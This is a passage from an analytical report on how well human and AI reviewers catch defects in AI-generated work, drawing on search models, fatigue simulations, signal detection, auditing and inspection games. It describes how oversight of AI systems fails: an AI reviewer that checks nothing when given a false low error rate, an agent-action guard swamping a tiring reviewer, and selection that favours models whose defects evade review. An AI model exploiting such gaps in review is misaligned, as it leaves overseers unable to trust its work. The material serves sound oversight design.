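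| 2% | No review | 2% |

When the AI system's defect rate falls from 7% to 6%, review no longer saves more time than it takes, so the team stops reviewing and the escaped share nearly doubles. The total time spent on review and defects still falls, because the team no longer spends 20 minutes on every change. At the illustrative team's 4% defect rate, no length of look saves enough time to justify the set-up. For the team's risky changes, which have a 12% defect rate, the best look is about 26 minutes. Reviewing those changes with a 26-minute look would save about 67 hours a week, compared with 42 hours for a 10-minute look.

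The preprint's most surprising result, the constant escape rate, depends on the exact search law and on the assumptions that each item has at most one defect and that reviewers raise no false alarms. If reviewers stop as soon as they find a problem, the escaped share in Lijo's example falls from 0.84% to 0.60% as the defect rate rises from 2% to 30%, so slightly more defects escape when the AI system is better. Nobody has yet tested the prediction on people.

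### The cost of trusting the AI too much

Few reviewers know the true defect rate. If a reviewer believes that it is m times lower than it really is, they stop too early, and the average loss per item is

κ × (m − 1 − ln m)

minutes, counting the later cost of the extra escapes. The formula applies only if the reviewer still looks at the item. Suppose the true rate is 20% and the reviewer believes it is 10%. They look for 22 minutes instead of 36, which saves 14 minutes, but the escaped share doubles from 3.3% to 6.7%. The additional escapes cost 20 minutes per item, so the net loss is about 6 minutes. A timesheet would show only the 14 minutes saved.

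Trusting too little causes a smaller loss than trusting too much. A reviewer who thought the rate was twice as high as it is would lose about 4 minutes per item. The gap between the two losses widens with the size of the mistake. For a factor of ten, the preprint gives losses of 6.7κ for too much trust and 1.4κ for too little.

People look for less time when they expect to find less. Fanshawe (2015), in *An empirical investigation into the role of subjective prior probability*, analysed two studies in which radiologists examined 30 chest X-rays, half of them normal. The radiologists spent an average of 8 to 10 seconds on each normal image when told that 30% of the X-rays showed disease, and 17 to 18 seconds when told that 73% did. Fanshawe calculated that these times were consistent with searching about half of the image in the first case and nearly all of it in the second.

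Lijo tested the effect on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5. It checked 40 one-page briefs, each with nine figures from three companies' accounts, and could look up one line of the accounts at a time. The prompt counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each wrong figure that reached the client as 10 hours. Twelve of the briefs (30%) contained a wrong figure. When the prompt gave the error rate as 30%, the reviewer let no wrong figures through. When the prompt gave it as 3%, the reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of the briefs, and 22.5% of all 40 went out with a wrong figure. By the prompt's time values, the reviewer saved about 21 minutes per brief but lost 135 minutes per brief later.

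The reviewer's arithmetic was correct, so the false error rate caused the damage. At a 3% error rate, checking all nine figures would take 27 minutes to prevent an expected loss of 18 minutes. A warning to treat that rate as unverified made little difference. In 26 of 40 reviews with the warning, the reviewer noted that the rate was unverified and then checked nothing, and 17.5% of the briefs went out with an error. A team should therefore be wary of giving its reviewers, human or AI, an error rate that it hasn't measured on its own work.

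The experiment supports the claim that too much trust makes review faster and worse, at least for one AI model with the costs written into its prompt. It doesn't test the constant escape rate, because nine lookups covered every figure and the reviewer could therefore finish the search, which the search law rules out. The reviewer also tended to check everything or nothing instead of gradually checking more as the error rate rose.

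### Making work easier to verify

Reducing κ helps whether the team's review hours are fixed or adjustable. If κ fell from 20 minutes to 10, a 10-minute look would catch 63% of defects instead of 39%, and under full review the illustrative team's weekly escapes would fall from about 24 to 15. At the best length of look, the same reduction would let reviewers catch about 60% more defects per hour, compared with about 19% more from halving the 5-minute set-up instead. Doing both would make reviewing the team's average change worthwhile, with a net gain of about 22 hours a week after allowing for false alarms.

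AI-written work may need more set-up time than human work. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), a study of what practitioners write about code review, describes a common complaint that AI-written code arrives without a design rationale and with no author to ask. Reviewers then have to reconstruct the intent before they can check the code against it. If that raised the set-up time from 5 minutes to 20, reviewers would catch 40% fewer defects per hour, even at the best review length. The team could recover some of this time by requiring every change to include the original request and the reasons for the main choices.

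Reviewers may be responding to the extra volume by spending less time on each item, which is the wrong response when set-up takes a long time. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that human reviewers in open-source AI research and development projects wrote fewer comments per thousand lines as signs of AI automation increased. The paper suggests that reviewers may be paying less attention, though cleaner code would also get fewer comments.

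Simpler changes probably reduce κ. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept code revisions. Developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the revisions were more complex, but labeling the code as written by a person or an AI had no clear effect. Rahman and colleagues also surveyed 239 practitioners, who put more emphasis on limited change size when deciding whether to trust AI-written changes than human-written ones. The survey records what reviewers say they value, so it can't show how many more defects they catch when changes are smaller.

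Splitting a change in two doesn't always help. If each half has a κ of 10 minutes and still needs 5 minutes of set-up, reviewers need 20 minutes in total to reach the catch rate they reached in 15 minutes on the whole change. Splitting saves time only if the halves are much easier to understand separately, as when the original change mixed two unrelated tasks.

Tests can expose some defects without using any of the reviewer's time. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* reports that a stronger set of tests rejected 18.6% of the AI-written changes that had passed the benchmark's original tests. But tests can also reject correct changes. When the researchers rechecked 60 changes that the stronger tests had rejected, they judged 8 to be correct. Most of those 8 had failed because a test required a detail that the request did not specify.

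Practitioners seem aware that passing tests is weak evidence. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 55% said working through the critical cases themselves would be enough evidence to approve an AI-written change, compared with 29% for a human-written one. They also relied less on test coverage for AI-written changes. A list of the critical cases, with the expected result for each, could save reviewers from thinking of most of them themselves.

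In a report, a source next to each claim serves the same purpose as a test. The AI reviewer in *Counting the Bandages* never overlooked an error once it had looked up the right line, so direct access to the evidence can probably make κ very short. The preprint predicts that sources, tests and clear displays of changes will reduce both escapes and total minutes, but doesn't test this.

A format that looks easier to check may not lower κ. For example, the new interface that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested didn't help people catch more wrong answers. Before adopting a new format, a team can plant similar defects in the old and new versions and give reviewers the same amount of time with each. If the catch rate isn't higher with the new format, it hasn't made defects easier to find.

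## When more reviewing makes each review worse

So far, we have assumed that a reviewer's catch rate depends on the time they spend on an item, but not on how many other items they review that day or how many of those are defective. Both probably matter. A tired reviewer may approve something they would have questioned in the morning, and a reviewer who hasn't seen a defect for weeks may stop expecting one.

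### The load that catches the most defects

Suppose a reviewer's catch rate falls by half a percentage point for every review in their day. At n reviews a day, it is

catch rate = 0.6 − 0.005n

Multiplying this by n gives the number of perfect reviews, in which the reviewer misses nothing, that would catch as many defects as the day's actual reviews. All these figures are illustrative.

| Reviews a day | Catch rate | Equivalent perfect reviews | Effect of one more review |
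|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 45% | 13.5 | +0.3 |
| 60 | 30% | 18 | 0 |
| 80 | 20% | 16 | −0.2 |
| 100 | 10% | 10 | −0.4 |

This reviewer catches the most defects at 60 reviews a day, and catches fewer at 100 than at 30. The total falls once the catch rate drops proportionally faster than the load rises. Going from 80 reviews to 88 adds 10% to the load but lowers the catch rate from 20% to 16%, a drop of a fifth. Between 30 and 60 reviews, the catch rate drops by a third, but the total still rises because the load doubles.

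Reviewing every change can then catch fewer defects than reviewing only some. The illustrative team produces 200 changes a working day. If it had two reviewers like this one, each would have to review 100 changes a day to cover them all, and together they would catch 4 of the week's 40 defects. If they each reviewed 60 a day and let the other 80 through unread, they would catch about 7.

Using the average catch rate in the break-even rule overstates what an additional review achieves. At 60 reviews a day, one more review would add nothing to the day's catches, because it would make the other 60 slightly worse. With the average rate, the estimated saving from reading a change with a 12% chance of a defect would still be 0.12 × 0.3 × 600, or about 22 minutes.

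Reviewing more items can reduce the total number of defects caught even if nobody gets tired. Under the search-time law, with a κ of 20 minutes and 5 minutes of set-up per item, a reviewer with eight hours catches the most defects by reviewing about 27 items, which catches as many as nearly 13 perfect reviews would. Reviewing 60 items in the same time leaves 3 minutes to look at each, and the total falls to the equivalent of about 8 perfect reviews. At 96 items, set-up takes all eight hours and leaves no time to look for defects.

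### A simulation of tiring reviewers

If tiredness affects only the later reviews in a day, more reviewing can still do harm by changing which items the reviewer sees while fresh, although an extra review at the end can't undo the earlier catches. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated this with 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, such as installing a package or deleting a folder. Turan labelled 83 of them dangerous, meaning they needed a person's approval or should never run. A guard that combined fixed rules with an AI model gave each action a risk score, ran low-scoring actions automatically, and escalated the rest to a simulated reviewer.

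The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a set capacity. After that, the catch rate falls by 2 percentage points with each additional review until it reaches 20%. The table shows the share of dangerous actions that the guard allowed or the reviewer missed.

| Reviews before tiredness sets in | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions let through at that rate | Dangerous actions let through if the guard escalates everything |
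|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating everything is worse because the harmless actions use up the reviewer's best attention, so the reviewer is tired when the dangerous ones arrive. In the model, this problem would disappear if the reviewer could take the riskiest actions first, because the extra reviews would all come at the end. Reviewers can do this with finished changes waiting in a queue, but it is much harder with a running agent that needs an answer before it can continue.

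The simulation used an assumed fatigue curve and no human participants. Turan acknowledges that the result follows directly from that curve and isn't a finding about real reviewers. The simulation still shows how much the assumption of a tireless reviewer matters. When Turan treated the reviewer as perfect and penalized the worst mistakes 50 times as heavily as a false alarm, the policy with the lowest total penalty was to escalate almost everything.

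A team shouldn't copy the 64% figure. Two-thirds of the test actions were dangerous, far more than in ordinary work, and the guard was poor at telling them from harmless ones. One person decided which actions counted as dangerous, and three AI models playing different kinds of reviewer agreed only moderately when they labelled the same actions. Real reviewers would probably let through a larger share of dangerous actions than the test reported, because they make mistakes even when fresh.

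### Measurements of busy reviewers

There seems to be no published curve showing how the catch rate of code or document reviewers changes with their daily load. Turan knows of none for people approving agents' actions either. The closest evidence is about attention within a single review.

In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) asked 106 developers to review a change that spanned five short files. The researchers planted one bug in the first file and a different bug in the last, and swapped the two files for half of the participants. One bug was an unhandled case in a discount rule, and the odds of finding it were 64% lower when its file came last. For example, if 60% of reviewers found it in the first file, about 35% would find it in the last. The position of the other bug, a missing "break" statement, made no difference. Participants also spent less time with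 the last file on their screens. The five files were only about 50 lines each, so the decline may have more to do with how people read a list than with exhaustion.

Project records show a similar but weaker pattern. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, examined 330,343 code changes from 182 projects. Of the files listed first in a change, 56.7% were later involved in a bug fix, compared with 61.5% of those listed 30th. Position may not be the cause, because review tools usually list files alphabetically and files near the end may differ in other ways. With each additional file in a change, the odds that any given file received a comment fell by about 8.7%, so ten more files would lower them by about 60%. Changes of about ten files had the lowest rate of later bug fixes, so smaller changes weren't always safer. Files that received comments were no less likely to need a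 later fix, so the number of comments is a poor measure of defects caught.

*Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (Paul, Turzo and Bosu, 2021) compared 516 Chromium OS code reviews that caught a security defect with 374 that missed one. Reviewers who had done more reviews in the past were less likely to catch the defect. The researchers suggest that these reviewers might be tired of reviewing or have less time for each change, or that ordinary reviewing might not teach people to spot security problems. The data can't separate these explanations, because the study counted a reviewer's past reviews, not how many they were doing at the time. The caught defects came from review comments and the missed ones from a bug tracker, so one group may have been harder to spot than the other.

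Most code reviewers do far fewer than 60 reviews a day. In five large open-source projects, *Factoring Expertise, Workload, and Turnover into Code Review Recommendation* (2023) found a median daily load of one or two reviews, and five to eight at the 95th percentile. Loads of 60 or 100 are more plausible for people who approve an agent's individual actions, which take seconds to read.

A team can measure how its catch rate changes with review load by planting defects on days with different loads. It would need about 160 planted defects at each load to reliably distinguish a 45% catch rate from a 30% one. It should assign the loads at random, because the work on naturally busy days may be harder to review.

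### Why reviewers miss more when defects are rare

A reviewer can also get worse at catching defects because the AI system improves and produces fewer of them. Suppose the reviewer flags any change that looks suspicious enough. Defective changes look more suspicious on average, but some sound ones look worse than some defective ones. A moderately suspicious change is worth flagging when defects are common, but when they are rare, most such changes are sound, so a sensible reviewer requires stronger evidence. This reduces false alarms, but the reviewer misses a larger share of the defects.

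Signal detection theory can quantify this. The next table assumes that the reviewer's suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for sound and defective changes. It also assumes that the reviewer knows the defect rate and sets the best threshold for flagging, treating a miss as about six times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio reproduces the illustrative reviewer's error rates when 4% of changes are defective.

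| Defect rate | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Caught per 1,000 changes | Escaped per 1,000 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15% | 36% | 170 | 30 |
| 8% | 39% | 13% | 49 | 31 |
| 4% | 60% | 5% | 16 | 24 |
| 2% | 78% | 1.5% | 4 | 16 |
| 1% | 90% | 0.4% | 1 | 9 |

When the AI system's defect rate falls from 20% to 8%, the number of escaped defects hardly changes, because the reviewer becomes less willing to flag anything. Below 8%, escapes fall, but more slowly than the defect rate. Halving the defect rate from 4% to 2% removes only about a third of the escapes. At a 2% defect rate, a team that still assumed the 60% miss rate it had measured with an old AI model would expect 12 escapes per 1,000 changes instead of 16.

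The reviewer in this model is as skilled and attentive at 1% as at 20%, but real reviewers might also lose skill. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that people lose the ability to step in when a system rarely needs them to, a problem the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 as an irony of automation. The paper recommends rotating reviewers and giving them work that keeps their skills up. It is a position paper based on other people's research and doesn't estimate how quickly the miss rate would rise.

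### Experiments with rare cancer cells

Epping and colleagues show how rarity affects people's judgments. Before the field experiment with prizes, they reanalysed laboratory data from university students who had sorted images of white blood cells into blasts (the cancerous type) and others. In one experiment, 57 students first sorted sets in which half of the images were blasts. The researchers then randomly assigned each student to sets with either 10% or 90% blasts. They told the students the percentage before each set and gave no feedback during the main task.

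When 10% of the images showed blasts, the students missed 51.1% of the blasts on average. As the share of blasts rose, misses became less common and false alarms more common. The images came from the same collection throughout, so harder images are unlikely to explain the difference in misses.

When the researchers drew seven students' answers for each image and took the majority view, misses fell at most percentages but rose at 10%. Majority voting also increases misses for the illustrative reviewers, because they too miss more than half of defects. When reviewers are all reluctant to flag, they also tend to miss the same defects, which further limits how much a second reader helps.

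The field experiment tested ways to counter this reluctance. In one condition, 50% of the feedback images were blasts instead of 20%, which reduced misses but increased false alarms. The researchers assigned users to conditions at random, so the balanced feedback very probably caused the difference.

Accepting more false alarms to miss fewer defects could suit a team whose misses take up much more time than its false alarms. For the illustrative team, lowering the miss rate by 10 percentage points would catch 4 more defects and save 2,400 minutes a week. Each extra point on the false-alarm rate would add 288 minutes of work, so the team would save time overall as long as that rate rose by less than about 8 points.

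Copying the experiment exactly would add 125 hours of reviewing a week for the illustrative team, though. A third of the images came with feedback, so the team would have to add 500 changes with known answers to its 1,000 real ones and seed defects in half of the added changes. A short daily practice set might have some of the same effect, but the experiment didn't test that.

Another method is to ask for a probability instead of a yes or no. Half of the users gave the probability that the image showed a blast. The researchers used the images with known answers to correct each person's probabilities, averaged nine people's corrected answers for each image, then corrected the average in the same way. The second correction mattered because the averages were too low. In one example, about three-quarters of the images that the group rated between 29% and 43% likely to be blasts were blasts.

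When 20% of the feedback images were blasts, a majority vote of nine people giving yes-or-no answers missed 28% of blasts. The corrected group probabilities missed about 9%, with a false-alarm rate of about 3%. Correcting each person's answers without correcting the group's raised individual misses to around 60%. The method therefore suits quick judgments that several people can make about the same item. A code review team with one reader per change could still ask for a probability and use seeded defects to decide how high it must be before someone investigates.

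### A company that doubled its output

These results suggest that AI coding tools could overwhelm reviewers, since they add more changes to review and may make defects rarer. One software company's experience is some evidence against a sudden disaster. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling each engineer's merged pull requests, or proposed code changes. Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, the average rose from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, or 2.09 times the baseline.

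The number of pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. AI review grew from 19% of pull requests to 84%.

The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. It would probably have risen if overloaded reviewers had let through a lot of obviously broken code. The share that developers merged fell gradually from 91% to 85%. After the researchers adjusted for the author, the month and the size of the change, developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

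A flat revert rate can rule out a large rise in defects that people notice quickly and choose to undo. It can't show that reviewers caught as many defects as before, because it depends on several things at once. With full coverage, it is roughly

revert rate = p × β × chance that someone notices an escaped defect and undoes the change

If a better AI model halved the defect rate from 4% to 2% while the miss rate doubled from 40% to 80%, the revert rate would stay the same. AI reviewers may also have caught defects that people no longer had time to find. Some escaped defects cause no visible trouble for months, and developers fix others with a new change instead of a revert. He et al. warn that merges, reverts and quick fixes don't capture all defects, incidents or harm to the code's maintainability. They also warn that a rapid rise in other pull requests lowers the share that are reverts.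 Even if that share stayed constant, three times as many pull requests would mean three times as many reverts.

In the review records, the median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. The extra load mostly added approvals that may have involved little checking. It didn't reduce the number of reviews with comments, as it would have if reviewers had passed the peak in the first table. By the end, about four times as many pull requests as before had no comment from a human reviewer.

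Three commented reviews a month is also a very light load compared with 60 a day. The company's experience suggests that an organisation can double a small review load without an obvious failure, but it is weak evidence about someone who approves agent actions all day. To find out whether its reviewers had become worse at catching defects, the company would have needed to test them with equally difficult seeded defects before and after the change.

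## Audits of workers who respond to being checked

So far, we have assumed that the defect rate depends only on the AI system. But someone, such as a developer, a contractor or a law firm, usually submits its work and decides how carefully to check it first. If submitters know that reviewers miss most defects, they may stop checking the work themselves. Financial auditors and tax authorities have long dealt with people who respond to being checked in this way.

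### The auditors' risk model

A company prepares its accounts, checks them with its own controls and then hands them to an outside auditor. PCAOB's *AS 1101*, the standard on audit risk from the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, defines a risk for each stage. Inherent risk is how prone an item is to a misstatement large enough to matter, before anyone considers the company's controls. Control risk is the risk that those controls won't prevent or detect the misstatement in time. Detection risk is the risk that the auditor's procedures will miss it as well. Auditors' usual formula multiplies the three:

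audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

The standard itself is less exact, calling audit risk "a function of" detection risk and the risk of misstatement without giving percentages. TSCPA's *Enhanced Auditor Guidance for Identifying and Assessing the Risk of Material Misstatement*, from a society of US accountants, describes the risk of misstatement as the product of inherent and control risk.

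If inherent and control risk multiply to 50%, an auditor who wants an audit risk of 5% can accept a detection risk of 10%. A reviewer who misses 60% of defects would leave an audit risk of 30%, six times the target. Five such reviewers reading everything would meet the target if their misses were independent, but not if there were many defects that all of them would miss. The alternative is to keep one reviewer and improve the earlier stages until inherent and control risk multiply to about 8%.

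In the illustrative team, the 4% defect rate could be the product of the first two risks. Perhaps 10% of changes are defective when the AI system writes them, and the developers who submit them find 60% of those defects. Reviewers miss 60% of the 40 defects that remain each week, so 24 escape. If the developers stopped checking, 100 defective changes would reach the reviewers each week and 60 would escape. The reviewers would catch 40 defects instead of 16, so they would seem more useful even though more defects were escaping.

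The multiplication works only if each rate applies to the defects that the previous stage missed. Developers probably find the easy defects first, which leaves harder ones for the reviewer. A team that seeds its review queue with defects the developers would have caught will therefore underestimate detection risk.

The PCAOB standard also requires auditors to test a company's controls before relying on them to assess control risk below the maximum. By the same reasoning, a team shouldn't assume a contractor's checks work just because the contractor says it performs them. The team could test those checks with seeded defects.

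### When skipping checks stops paying

The economic argument for deterrence compares what people gain by breaking a rule with what they expect to lose. This approach came from the economist Gary Becker, and *Economic Crime*, an encyclopedia article, describes how Allingham and Sandmo applied it to people deciding whether to declare all their income.

A contractor delivering AI work faces a similar choice. Let G be the time it gains by skipping its own checks and S the penalty if a reviewer finds the resulting defect. With coverage f and a catch rate of 1 − β, skipping the checks doesn't pay if

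f(1 − β)S > G

Suppose the checks take 5 hours and the penalty is 20 hours of unpaid work. A perfect reviewer would need to examine just over 25% of deliveries to deter the contractor from skipping the checks. A reviewer with a 60% miss rate would need to examine just over 62.5%. At an 80% miss rate, the expected penalty is only 4 hours even if the reviewer examines every delivery, so the contractor still saves time by skipping the checks. The reviewer can deter the contractor only if the miss rate is below 75%.

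*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) derives the same kind of threshold for countries that sign arms-control treaties. A country complies if β is below 1/(1 + d/b), where d is its gain from an undetected violation and b is its loss from a detected one. The contractor gains 5 hours if the reviewer notices nothing and loses a net 15 hours otherwise, so the threshold is again 75%.

The team could instead raise the penalty to anything above 25 hours, which would be enough with full coverage and an 80% miss rate. But harsh penalties also punish honest mistakes. The calculation so far also assumes that unchecked work always has a defect and checked work never does. If 60% of unchecked deliveries and 10% of checked ones were defective, skipping the checks would raise the chance of a defect by only 50 percentage points. At a 60% miss rate and a 20-hour penalty, the required coverage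 would then double to 125%, which is impossible.

False alarms also weaken deterrence, because a contractor has less reason to be careful if careful work is penalised too. If every flag brought the 20-hour penalty, the expected penalty for careless work would exceed that for careful work by f(1 − β − α)S. At the 51% miss rate and 26% false-alarm rate of Kaufman and Murali's programmers, the difference would be 4.6 hours even under full coverage, less than the time a contractor would save by skipping the checks. The team should therefore confirm a defect before penalising anyone.

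A thorough later check can support a weak reviewer. *Unannounced Interim Inspections* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2011) models a nuclear facility that receives two surprise inspections during a period such as a year, then a final inspection that always uncovers a violation. The operator gains more the longer a violation goes undetected. If there are no false alarms and the surprise inspections miss nothing, the penalty needed to deter violations is at least a third of what the operator would gain from violating the rules all year. This minimum rises to 56% of that gain at a 60% miss rate, and to 71% at an 80% miss rate. Even surprise inspections that miss 80% of violations help, because the final inspection limits what a violator can gain.

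Avenhaus and Krieger expect the costs of false alarms to be very small relative to the other terms, so they conclude that planners can ignore false alarms. The error rates in experiments on AI work suggest that a review team can't assume these costs will be so small.

### The inspection game

The deterrence formula treats coverage as fixed, but a team that finds no careless work may decide to audit less. Submitters may then check their work less, which gives the team a reason to audit more. Game theorists call this an inspection game. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) traces the subject to studies of arms control in the 1960s and treats inspection as a statistical test in which someone has an interest in the result.

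The usual solution is an equilibrium in which each side acts unpredictably, and neither can do better by changing its own behaviour. The team audits just often enough that submitters gain nothing either way by skipping their checks. Submitters are careless just often enough that the team gains nothing either way by auditing. If an audit takes k hours and catching a careless delivery saves the team L hours, then

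share of deliveries audited = G / [(1 − β)S]

share of careless deliveries = k / [(1 − β)L]

Both shares have the catch rate in the denominator, so both rise as reviewers miss more defects. *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) gives an equilibrium of this form for an inspector who sometimes misses violations. In that model, the inspector also collects the violator's fine, which the formulas here replace with the team's saving, L.

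The table uses the contractor's figures, so an audit takes 1 hour and catching a careless delivery saves 10 hours. In this example, every careless delivery contains a defect and no careful one does.

| Miss rate | Deliveries audited | Careless deliveries | Caught per 100 deliveries | Escaped per 100 deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25% | 10% | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 30% | 36% | 14% | 3.6 | 10.7 |
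| 60% | 62.5% | 25% | 6.3 | 18.8 |
| 70% | 83% | 33% | 8.3 | 25 |
| 80% | 100% | 100% | 20 | 80 |

As the miss rate rises from 0% to 70%, the team audits more than three times as many deliveries, and more than three times as many defects escape. At 80%, even auditing every delivery doesn't deter submitters, and all of them skip the checks. The team still audits everything because each audit saves more time than it takes.

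Worse reviewers also catch more defects. As long as deterrence is possible, the team catches a quarter of careless deliveries at every miss rate, because extra audits exactly make up for the misses. Careless deliveries increase with the miss rate, so the number caught increases too. A manager who judged reviewers by their confirmed catches would prefer those who missed 70% of defects to those who missed none.

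The full model by Avenhaus and colleagues also allows false alarms. As Kolokoltsov and colleagues summarise it, the inspector chooses the test with the lowest miss rate against the violation that is hardest to find. This makes sense for arms control, where a violator wants to hide something. A worker who skips their checks doesn't choose which defects remain, so the average miss rate for the defects those checks would have removed is a better guide.

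Oddly, a harsher penalty also doesn't reduce careless work in equilibrium. At a 60% miss rate, if the penalty rose from 20 hours to 40, the team would respond by halving the share of deliveries it audits, and 25% of deliveries would still be careless. Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025) dispute this result in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*. They simulated limited numbers of citizens and inspectors who copy more successful peers, with inspections that never miss a crime. Crime was usually eliminated when penalties were either high or barely larger than the gain from crime, and intermediate penalties worked worst.

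The simulation's result depends on one of the behaviours eventually disappearing by chance, after which nobody is left to copy it. A contractor could start skipping checks without having seen anyone else do it, so the simulation is weak evidence that a harsh penalty would end carelessness for good. But it does give a reason to doubt that real people settle into the exact percentages in the table.

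### Committing to an audit rate

The team can do much better by announcing an audit rate and keeping to it. At a 60% miss rate, if the team committed to auditing 65% of deliveries, submitters would do worse by skipping the checks than by doing them. If submitters responded as the model assumes, careless deliveries would fall from 25% to zero. The team would spend 0.65 hours per delivery on audits, compared with 2.5 hours on audits and escaped defects in the equilibrium without a commitment.

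Game theorists call it inspector leadership when an inspector credibly announces how readily they will raise an alarm. Avenhaus shows that this can induce compliance even when some alarms are false. A more sensitive test raises more false alarms but misses fewer violations, and the inspector chooses the sensitivity at which the inspected party no longer gains from a violation.

The commitment to audit is hard to keep because audits that succeed in deterring carelessness find nothing. Under the break-even rule for finished work, the team would stop auditing, since the rule counts only the defects that reviewers catch. A team that wants to deter carelessness has to compare the cost of audits with the defects that would appear without them.

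The same difficulty arises with ticket inspection on public transport, where fines leave out the fares that people pay because they expect inspections. Avenhaus recounts a 1997 newspaper report that Munich's city treasurer had complained that fines covered only about half the cost of ticket inspectors. If the inspectors checked every passenger, everyone would pay the fare and the inspectors would collect no fines. In the simple model, the best inspection rate is the fare divided by the fine, and Munich's figures came close to that.

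How the team chooses which deliveries to audit also matters. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) models an inspector with a fixed number of visits, which the other side can count. If the inspector commits to the equilibrium strategy, the other side complies as long as visits remain. A team that used up its quarterly audits in the second month would have no deterrent in the third. It can avoid this by giving every delivery the same chance of an audit, regardless of what happened to the previous one.

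Submitters also need to understand that an audit hasn't changed their chance of being checked again. Beer, Erard and colleagues (2025) describe experiments in which people reported less income after an audit, known as the bomb-crater effect. Researchers often attribute it to a mistaken belief that a second audit is very unlikely to follow the first. Beliefs about the penalty can matter too. In *Tax Compliance and Perceptions of the Risks of Detection and Criminal Prosecution*, Klepper and Nagin surveyed people about a hypothetical taxpayer and found that the perceived risk of prosecution appeared to be a powerful deterrent. The survey measured people's intentions, which may differ from how they file their taxes.

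### What tax examiners miss

Trained examiners with legal powers also miss a great deal. In *An Econometric Analysis of Income Tax Evasion and Its Detection*, Feinstein (1991) estimated that the average examiner at the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) found about 50% of evaded income. He used 2,267 audited returns from 1982 and 3,050 from 1985, and the result was about the same in both years.

Nobody knew the true amount of evasion on these returns, so Feinstein estimated two equations together, a method called detection-controlled estimation. One predicted how much each taxpayer evaded from income, occupation and other characteristics. The other predicted what fraction the examiner detected, with a separate effect for each of the 43 examiners per year who had at least 15 cases. If one examiner found much less than others on similar returns, the model attributed part of the difference to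 evasion that the examiner had missed.

To estimate total evasion, Feinstein multiplied the detected amount by 1.94 for 1982 and 1.96 for 1985, with wide 90% confidence intervals of plus or minus 0.42 and 0.49. He urged caution about the absolute detection rates because it is hard to separate statistically how much people evade from how much examiners find. His model also assumed that examiners never reported evasion that hadn't happened. Because the figures are old, they are more useful as evidence that professional audits can miss a lot than as a current estimate for the IRS.

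The 50% is a share of evaded income, so it isn't quite a miss rate. According to the model, examiners usually found part of the evasion on a return, and seldom all or none. This difference matters little for deterrence if the penalty is proportional to the amount found. Given the contractor's costs, a reviewer who found half of the problem on average would have to examine more than 50% of deliveries.

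Examiners' detection rates also varied widely, from 40% to 70% even in a version of the model that reduced the differences. The coverage needed to deter the contractor would be 62.5% at the lowest rate and 36% at the highest. Seniority did not reliably predict who found more. Senior examiners found 37% of evasion in 1982 and junior examiners 50%, but in 1985 senior examiners found 52% and junior examiners 34%.

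A review team could use this method by assigning deliveries to reviewers at random and comparing how many confirmed defects each one finds. If one reviewer found twice as many as another over several months, the second probably missed at least half of the defects in their deliveries. The team would still need seeded defects, because the comparison can't reveal defects that both reviewers miss. Feinstein's results also don't show how strongly audits deter evasion, because the IRS treated each taxpayer's chance of an audit as sensitive and didn't release it to researchers.

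### When the AI system responds to review

Human review of an AI system's work is not enough to make this analysis apply. In *Inspection Games over Time*, Avenhaus and Krieger (2020) distinguish inspection games from quality control, where faults arise by chance rather than from an adversary's strategy. If the AI system stays the same after reviewers reject a change, the rejection doesn't affect its next change. The earlier calculations then apply, because they assume a defect rate that doesn't depend on review.

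Feedback matters if the developer trains the system on reviewers' verdicts or a team uses them to choose between systems. In both cases, missed defects count as successes. Suppose that 4% of one model's changes are defective and reviewers miss a quarter of those defects, as programmers did with the refund error in *Looks Fine to Me*. Another model has a 6% defect rate, but its defects resemble the back-to-back class error, which 11 of 12 programmers missed. If reviewers flag 5% of sound changes from either model, they will approve about 92% of the first model's work and 95% of the second's.

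A team that chose the model with the higher approval rate would pick the second, and 55 defects per 1,000 changes would escape review instead of 10. This would happen even if neither model intended it. Reviewing more changes would only make the team more confident in the wrong choice. To compare the models fairly, the team needs results that don't depend on the same reviewers noticing the defect, such as results from tests for known kinds of error.
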